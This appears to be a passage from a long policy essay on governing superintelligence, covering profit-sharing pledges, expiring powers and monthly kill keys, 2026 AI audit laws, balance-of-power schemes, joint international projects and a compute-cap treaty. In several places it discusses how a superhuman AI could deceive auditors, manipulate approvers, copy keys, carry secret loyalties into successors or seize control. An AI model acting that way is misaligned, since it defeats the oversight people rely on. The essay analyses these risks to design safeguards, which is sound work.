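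For example, a company might promise to give away 20% of any profits above 1% of world output. If world output were $100 trillion a year and the company earned $3 trillion, it would owe 20% of $2 trillion, or $400 billion. That is about $50 a year for every person on Earth. A company that thought it had a one in a thousand chance of earning that much would put the promise's expected cost for that year at $400 million.

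This low expected cost makes it easier to persuade a company to sign early. O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that American corporate law permits such a promise.

An enforceable clause would let people receive some of the benefits without relying on the leader's generosity. But the clause shares only money, and someone who receives $50 a year is no closer to transcending. It also takes effect only if the company reports a profit, so a front-runner that spent all its income on more computers, or used its AI to gain power without selling anything, might owe nothing.

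Companies can also abandon such commitments before they become expensive. OpenAI dropped its cap on shareholders' returns when it restructured in 2025. A clause would therefore work only if someone outside the company had the right to enforce it and courts were strong enough to collect from what might be the richest organization in history.

### Powers that expire

People who accept a guardian in an emergency can still set a date on which its powers end. Its restrictions on other minds then lapse unless somebody acts to continue them. The early singularity scenario instead assumes that the first mind will lift its restrictions when the time comes.

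How well limits on emergency powers work depends on who can extend those powers. In the United States, Congress could originally end a national emergency by its own vote, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision undermined that power. Since 1985 Congress has needed a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 it voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued.

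The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter arrangement in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). A president could act alone for only a week or two. The legislature could then extend the powers for about two months at a time, with a simple majority for the first extension, 60% of the votes for the second, 70% for the third, and 80% for every later one. A government with the support of 75% of the legislature could keep its powers for a little over six months before it had to persuade some of its opponents.

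Engineers could apply the same idea to an AI system by making its computers shut down unless people outside the project supplied a new digital key every month. This would fail if the project secretly moved the system to other computers, or if the keyholders had come to depend on it. If a hospital system or an air defence network would stop working without the key, they would have a strong reason to renew it.

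### What the law requires in late 2026

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes significantly further than the laws of California and New York. The audits are annual and apply to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later.

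Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the law applies to any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, which means practically every major developer in the world.

SB 315 is binding, but it targets disasters other than a quiet coup. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, summarizes the catastrophic risks the law covers as incidents in which a model materially contributes to mass casualties or property damage by helping with weapons, attacking autonomously or escaping its developer's control. In a quiet coup, a model might kill nobody and obey its developer perfectly. The auditors also check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so if the framework doesn't mention secret loyalties, they may have no reason to look for them.

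California's SB 53, which served as a model for the Illinois law, has a similar gap. Its provision on crimes committed by an AI covers only those without meaningful human oversight, so it would not cover a takeover that a chief executive personally supervised.

On 9 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the auditors themselves, SB 813 and AB 1405. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that auditors must register with the state from 2029 and may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone who had major responsibility for the same work at the audited company in the previous twelve months. SB 813 adds a voluntary state credential for organizations that meet a higher standard.

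These rules bind auditors, but neither law requires a developer to hire one, though doing so may reduce the developer's legal liability. On 18 September Newsom ordered the state to bring forward some of the deadlines by about a year. Mondaq reports that his order also raises the possibility of placing verifiers inside AI companies and creating a "kill switch" that the government would verify. If California adopts these ideas, it will come closer to constraining a leader who ignores the audits.

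The European Union has the strongest powers over the models themselves. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", secure their models and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale or order its withdrawal from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

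The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public security or to society as a whole, so the Commission could argue that it covers a seizure of power. But the voluntary code that helps developers comply singles out weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Act also exempts AI that a government uses only for military or national security purposes, and a government planning to hold everyone else back could claim that its AI is exempt.

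The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is not binding. President Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control: safeguards inside the company, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The companies don't have to use the same auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

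The companies have since agreed on dates. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, they promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January.

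The Accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits the companies to ensuring that models don't hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways". This wording fits the accidents of 2026 but not a coup, in which a leader would intend the hacking.

An outside auditor might notice something suspicious. A board committee could restrain a chief executive, but Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

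Congress may add binding national rules. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July, would have barred states from adding new requirements on audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, released an outline on 19 November that would keep stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text is not yet public.

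*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version of Trahan's bill would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. A secret loyalty could most easily spread from one model to the next at this stage. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the chances of a stricter bill, but Trahan's Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes and Trump could veto the bill.

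Neither the state laws nor the Accord lists a seizure of power by a developer's own leaders as a risk to prevent. The clearest written rule against helping with such a seizure is in Anthropic's constitution, which Anthropic can rewrite.

### Whether human rules could bind a superhuman mind

One objection is that these arrangements would be useless once the first mind has transcended, because it could persuade the approvers, deceive the auditors and copy the expired keys. Vinge made a similar argument about confinement, and an Illinois statute does not solve this problem.

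The usual reply is that the rules can affect what kind of superintelligence comes first even if they can't control it, because they apply to people first. They limit what developers can build, who can change it and who sees the results before any mind is too capable for the rules to control. If auditors find a secret loyalty in a model of ordinary ability, its makers can't pass that loyalty on to a superhuman successor. If five people must approve the final training run, one ambitious founder can't start it alone.

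Designers could also make some of the limits part of the mind's goals. By Omohundro's argument, a mind that truly wanted human approval before restricting anyone would try to keep wanting it as it improved. But its designers would have to get that goal right, and a mind that only wanted people to say yes could manipulate them into saying it. The arrangement would therefore still depend on the first mind having good values, although more people would have had a chance to check them.

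Sharing access could keep working for longer than the other safeguards. Several groups with systems of similar strength can use those systems to watch each other, so no human has to outthink a superintelligence unaided. This would fail in a hard takeoff if one system became far stronger than the rest within days.

The reply also depends on the rules taking effect in time. If someone builds the first mind before 2028, the Illinois audit requirement will not yet apply. A government that secretly builds one for its own use doesn't need customers in Illinois, California or Europe, so it can ignore the laws there.

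## Arrangements that avoid a single leader

The laws and safeguards described so far are meant to restrain whoever takes the lead. Other proposals would avoid having a leader at all. Many minds could develop together and keep each other in check, countries could build superintelligence jointly, or everyone could agree not to build it yet.

### Many minds in balance

David Brin and Alexander Chislenko, a transhumanist who had left the Soviet Union, commented on Vinge's essay in 1998, and neither wanted a guardian. Chislenko's ideal was "a free-market Society of Mind", in which many independent minds with different goals coordinate by agreement. He wanted to avoid a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg", a reference to the collective mind in *Star Trek*.

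In *Some thoughts on multi-agent systems and "hyper-economy"*, Chislenko (1997) told the Extropians list that he was interested in systems made of fairly independent parts, such as ecologies, economies and software. In the "hypereconomy" he later described, agents would tell each other in detail what they valued and how useful things were to them, which a market mostly reduces to a price. Some agents would coordinate the others and settle who owned which knowledge, without coercion. Chislenko also wanted safeguards to keep the system balanced, but left most of the details to future research on contracts, game theory and secure communication.

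Brin's comment suggests openness as one safeguard. He thought that science, justice, democracy and free markets all depend on people holding each other accountable, which they can do only if information flows openly. If everyone can see what the strongest mind is doing, the others can object early and act together against it.

The best argument for a balance of power is that it works without anyone knowing in advance which mind is benevolent. Suppose there are ten equally strong minds, each with an independent 20% chance of turning hostile, and it takes six to overpower the rest. The chance that at least six turn hostile is about 0.6%, compared with 20% for a single leader of the same character.

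But this assumes that the majority can stop the minority. If any one hostile mind could destroy everything, the chance of disaster with the same ten minds would be 89%. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) warns that superintelligence might discover a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build. Openness would then help only if the others could see someone building the device and had time to stop it.

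### What competition might eliminate

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how a balance of power could end badly even if nobody attacked anyone. He imagined a world of uploads who can copy themselves and modify their own minds. Those who earn the most can afford the most copies, so whatever helps a mind earn more will spread.

Many things people value might not help uploads compete. Humans evolved to enjoy music, jokes and play, perhaps partly because skill at them showed others that a person was healthy and clever. But if uploads can prove their abilities with a reliable test, they no longer need to show off, and those who work all the time will outcompete those who don't. In a bleaker version, uploads hand more and more of their thinking to specialized software because it works better, until the economy is still growing but nobody conscious is left to benefit.

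A rough calculation shows how quickly this might happen. Suppose that 1% of uploads reinvest everything they earn, while the other 99% spend a tenth of their income on leisure and so grow 10% more slowly. The group that reinvests everything will make up half the population after it has doubled about 66 times. This takes about 1,300 years if the group doubles every twenty years, which gives people plenty of time to notice and respond, but only five and a half years if it doubles every month.

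Competition has sometimes spread ways of life that were worse for the people living them. Early farmers were often shorter and sicker than the foragers before them, but farming spread because it fed more people on the same land. Still, Bostrom presented his scenarios as possibilities, and they depend on enjoyment using resources without helping a mind compete. Rest and play may make minds more inventive, in which case competition would favour some of both.

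Bostrom argued that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits succeed. In the example, a tax on the workaholics' extra growth would stop them from taking over. But they could move anywhere that didn't collect it, so the tax would have to apply everywhere. This is why he thought the remedy required a singleton.

A democratic world republic, one of Bostrom's own examples of a singleton, might serve instead of one benevolent mind if it collected this one tax and enforced a ban on doomsday devices. Bostrom and colleagues say that stabilizing the world might involve either central control of a dangerous technology or a monitoring system that catches people before they misuse it. They also suggest that it could be worth favouring a path that gives some actor a decisive advantage to use if coordination is about to fail. But the evolutionary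 argument supports common rules, which several minds could enforce together.

Ordinary humans also have reason to worry about a balance of power, because it protects only those strong enough to take part. Between 1772 and 1795, Prussia, Russia and Austria kept their power roughly balanced by dividing all of Poland among themselves. Superhuman minds could likewise divide up the resources that humans need.

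Sandberg, in his comment on Vinge, offered a more hopeful comparison from economics. Even a group that is better at everything gains by specializing and trading with a less advanced one, so the strong have a reason to keep the weak as partners. Trade does benefit both sides, but it doesn't guarantee that the weak can earn a living. A superintelligence might pay a human less for a day's work than a day's food costs. Humans would be safer if they owned part of the economy before the balance formed, and if the strongest minds had agreed to respect property.

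### The plan to share the atom

If rivals can't trust each other to build a dangerous technology separately, they might build it together. The United States proposed something like this in 1946, during its nuclear monopoly. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee on international control, and a board of consultants led by the public official David Lilienthal did most of the committee's work. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, was the board's most influential scientist.

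The consultants concluded that it wouldn't be enough for countries to promise not to make bombs and let inspectors check. Many of the steps towards a power plant are also steps towards a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what each government intended to do with its plants. The Acheson-Lilienthal report therefore proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still do safer work, such as research with small reactors.

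This would make cheating much easier to recognize. If only the authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owner claimed to be doing. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. A government could seize those on its own territory, but everyone would notice, and the consultants hoped that others would have about a year to respond before that government had bombs.

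Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy atomic bombs before they agreed on the controls. The Soviets also refused to give up the veto. On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without the Soviets, and the negotiations produced no agreement.

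Neither side was willing to go first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to open up their country and stop their own project while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have had to destroy their bombs and trust the Soviets to accept inspectors later. Even if both had disarmed at the same moment, the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb and the Soviets would not.

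Gentler terms might not have helped. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb project in August 1945 and may never have intended to accept a plan that stopped it. The United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini in July 1946, during the negotiations.

For superintelligence, this suggests that a joint project would be easier to agree on before anyone has a decisive lead. A front-runner that has built the first superhuman mind would be asking its rivals to stop while it kept the only one. Even an offer to share it could look like a trick to keep them from catching up.

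### A joint project for superintelligence

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban all other such work. In 2024 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, suggested a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. Countries and companies would pool their resources in one civilian project, possibly with several sites.

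In 2025, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought proposed Intelsat as another model. The United States and its partners founded the organization in 1964 to build a worldwide network of communications satellites.

A joint AGI project would have to decide how to divide votes among its members. At Intelsat, a country's votes depended on its share of the investment, and the United States began with 61%. Important decisions needed the votes of the largest member plus at least another 12.5 percentage points. The United States could therefore block any decision, but needed some support from other members to pass important ones. The same rules would constrain the strongest member of an AGI project, but the other members couldn't act without it. The United States might accept this more readily than an equal vote. China probably wouldn't accept it, and a project without China would still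 have a rival.

Someone must also hold the model. MAGIC would keep it in a highly secure institution, but that institution has to be in some country, whose army could seize it. Members could encrypt the model and each keep part of the key, so no government could start it alone. But the computers have to decrypt the model to run it, and whoever controls them might then be able to copy it.

The benefits are easier to divide, at least in principle. Intelsat's members shared its earnings in proportion to their investments. The same rule for AI would leave poor countries with almost nothing. MAGIC would distribute the benefits equitably among the countries that signed, so even a country with no AI industry would have a reason to join. Its members would still have to decide what "equitably" means. If every country got the same amount, each person in Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, would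 get roughly 140,000 times as much as each person in India.

The best argument for a joint project is that its members have no reason to race each other. In the race model, this is like reducing enmity to zero, so the project could spend years on precautions if nobody outside it was close behind. The project would also have to explain its plans to governments that distrust each other, which would make it harder for one person to choose the machine's goals in secret.

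The main objection is that a joint project could still produce a single superhuman leader. If that machine's goals are wrong, the number of governments that approved the project makes little difference. Supporters can reply that more people would have checked those goals, with more time, than in any private company. That improves the odds that the first mind is benevolent, but people would still depend on it.

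### A treaty to stop

An agreed halt avoids this problem by having nobody build such a mind for now. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely and controllably. The statement doesn't specify how governments would enforce the ban or decide that the public had agreed.

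A month later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), filled in many of the details with a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Earlier drafts included *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

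The MIRI draft limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI. It counts this in FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations that a computer performs:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the training.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.

The treaty's limits are strict enough that they would forbid anyone to train another model on the scale of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models.

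To enforce the limits, the coalition would find the world's AI chips and track new ones as factories made them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside a monitored facility. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the largest permitted unmonitored cluster would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone who wanted to cheat by going much further would have to hide many more chips.

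The treaty also restricts research, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years, a developer could match today's 10²⁴-FLOP model with about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, below the level inspectors would monitor. Eventually, inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

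The treaty's strongest point is that nobody has to trust the first superhuman mind or its makers. It also gives researchers time to learn how to make such a mind safe. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. They suggest lifting it after alignment researchers have had several years of success, there is agreement on which methods work, and a carefully monitored global project is ready to continue, so the halt could lead into joint development.

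Critics can object that the treaty creates a guardian of its own. An executive council, initially only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and governments would monitor chips and researchers worldwide. They could use these powers against political opponents. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think the present course is worse, because a private company may build superintelligence with perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This is a good reply if superintelligence is close, but if it is many decades away, people might live under surveillance for a long time to prevent something nobody could have built anyway.

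### Slowing down without stopping

Governments could also slow development without banning it. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title that September.

A treaty could do this by raising the limit on computation a little each year. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation used to train the leading models has been growing four- or fivefold a year. If better methods also triple what developers can do with each operation every year, effective computation grows about 13.5-fold annually. If a treaty let the limit only double each year, effective computation would grow sixfold, and the growth that now takes a year would take about 17 months. If the treaty froze the limit, the same growth would take about 28 months. A limit on computation can therefore slow development considerably,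 but bringing development close to a halt would probably require restrictions on research.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, which would have to lead such a treaty, took a much smaller step at a summit in September 2026. According to the government announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they agreed to discuss risks and benefits, to meet again by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the result the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

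Neither the US nor China agreed to limit what its companies build. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi Jinping said that AI should always be under human control.

Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected little more than a system of warnings. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might trigger a warning. But each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two governments would have to agree which were serious enough to share. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thought the summit may already have achieved nearly as much as relations between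 the two countries allow.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the warning channel was still under development on 12 November.

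A channel like this could be the first step toward a treaty, which Scher and colleagues expect to grow in stages, beginning with measures that build confidence. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and later that year signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But they didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. If AI diplomacy moves at that speed, a halt could come too late to stop anyone.

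### If someone cheats

Cheating is most dangerous under a halt, because everyone who obeys stops advancing. Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance each year of finding a secret project. They would have about a 66% chance of finding a three-year project before it finished, and about a 97% chance if it took ten years. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and the factories that make them, which might force a cheat to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided to allow the chips so that people could keep using present AI, and accepted that cheats could move faster as a result.

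Someone might also break the treaty openly. The coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions but could go on to disrupt the project, which would bring back the dangers of sabotage. A country with nuclear weapons might threaten to use them if anyone attacked its data centres, so the strength of a halt depends on how willing its members are to confront such a country.

A member of a joint project could cheat by bringing its scientists home and using what they had learned. Britain did this openly with the atomic bomb. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and after Congress cut off most cooperation in 1946, they helped Britain build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. The other members of an AGI project could respond better than countries that had agreed to a halt, since they would already have an advanced system.

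A balance of power among several minds is the arrangement least vulnerable to a little cheating. If one mind secretly gets a few weeks ahead, the others may still be strong enough together to contain it. But in a hard takeoff, a lead that short could end the balance, and the members would have no treaty, and no inspectors to warn them.

### Who could seize control

Each arrangement could produce the single leader it is meant to avoid. In February 1998 Chislenko told the Extropians mailing list what he had seen when the Soviet Union collapsed. Dissidents had made great sacrifices to bring the system down, but party officials, the military, industrial managers and the mafia were in a much better position to profit from the change. They turned the control they already had into legal ownership, while ordinary people lost their savings.

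This is a warning for his own free market of minds. If it begins when a few companies own most of the computers, those companies' minds will probably dominate it, even if the rules are fair. They might also merge or form a cartel. A balance would need someone to break up alliances that grew too strong, which might again require common institutions.

A joint project is easier to seize because everything valuable is in one place. The country that hosts it could expel the others, as the United States largely did to Britain in 1946, despite a wartime agreement to keep working together. A group inside the project could also take over without any country's help. Separate sites would make both harder, but only if no site could run the model alone.

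Under a halt, there would be no superintelligence to seize, but governments would have gathered most of the world's AI chips into a limited number of monitored facilities and would know who the best researchers were. A government that wanted to leave the treaty could take over the facilities on its territory and start building a superintelligence at once. The coalition could spread the facilities among countries, as was proposed for uranium plants in 1946, so that no country would gain too much by seizing the ones it hosted.

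### What delay costs

A balance among many minds requires no delay, so it appeals to people who expect to die soon. But nobody can easily slow down under this arrangement if safety research falls behind.

A twenty-year halt would have the largest downside. At today's rate, about 1.2 billion people would die during it, though a superintelligence could not have saved all of them. In Bostrom's timing models, the best wait is usually shorter, but the models include only people now alive. The treaty would let people keep using existing AI and develop specialized systems, possibly including some that search for new medicines, so some of the benefits would remain.

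A joint project could choose its own pace, at least until an outsider caught up. It might finish before a halt would end, because its researchers could study advanced systems directly while working on safety. But governments can take years to agree on where to put a laboratory, and they would also have to agree on a superhuman mind's goals.

### Whether people could change their minds

A halt is the easiest to undo, since governments could allow training again and developers would still have the chips, and it could also easily be undone too early. If both members of the council had to renew the treaty regularly, either could end it by refusing, but if both had to agree to lift the restrictions, either could keep them in place forever.

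The members of a joint project can replace its leaders, change its rules or close it at any time before it creates a mind they can't control. After that, their votes matter only if the mind respects them, so the decision to create it should require a much larger majority than other decisions.

People could not easily undo a balance once the minds in it were superhuman, because they would have to persuade or defeat all of those minds, including any that had left Earth. Some people may still prefer a balance because, if it turned out badly, they might have a powerful mind on their side.
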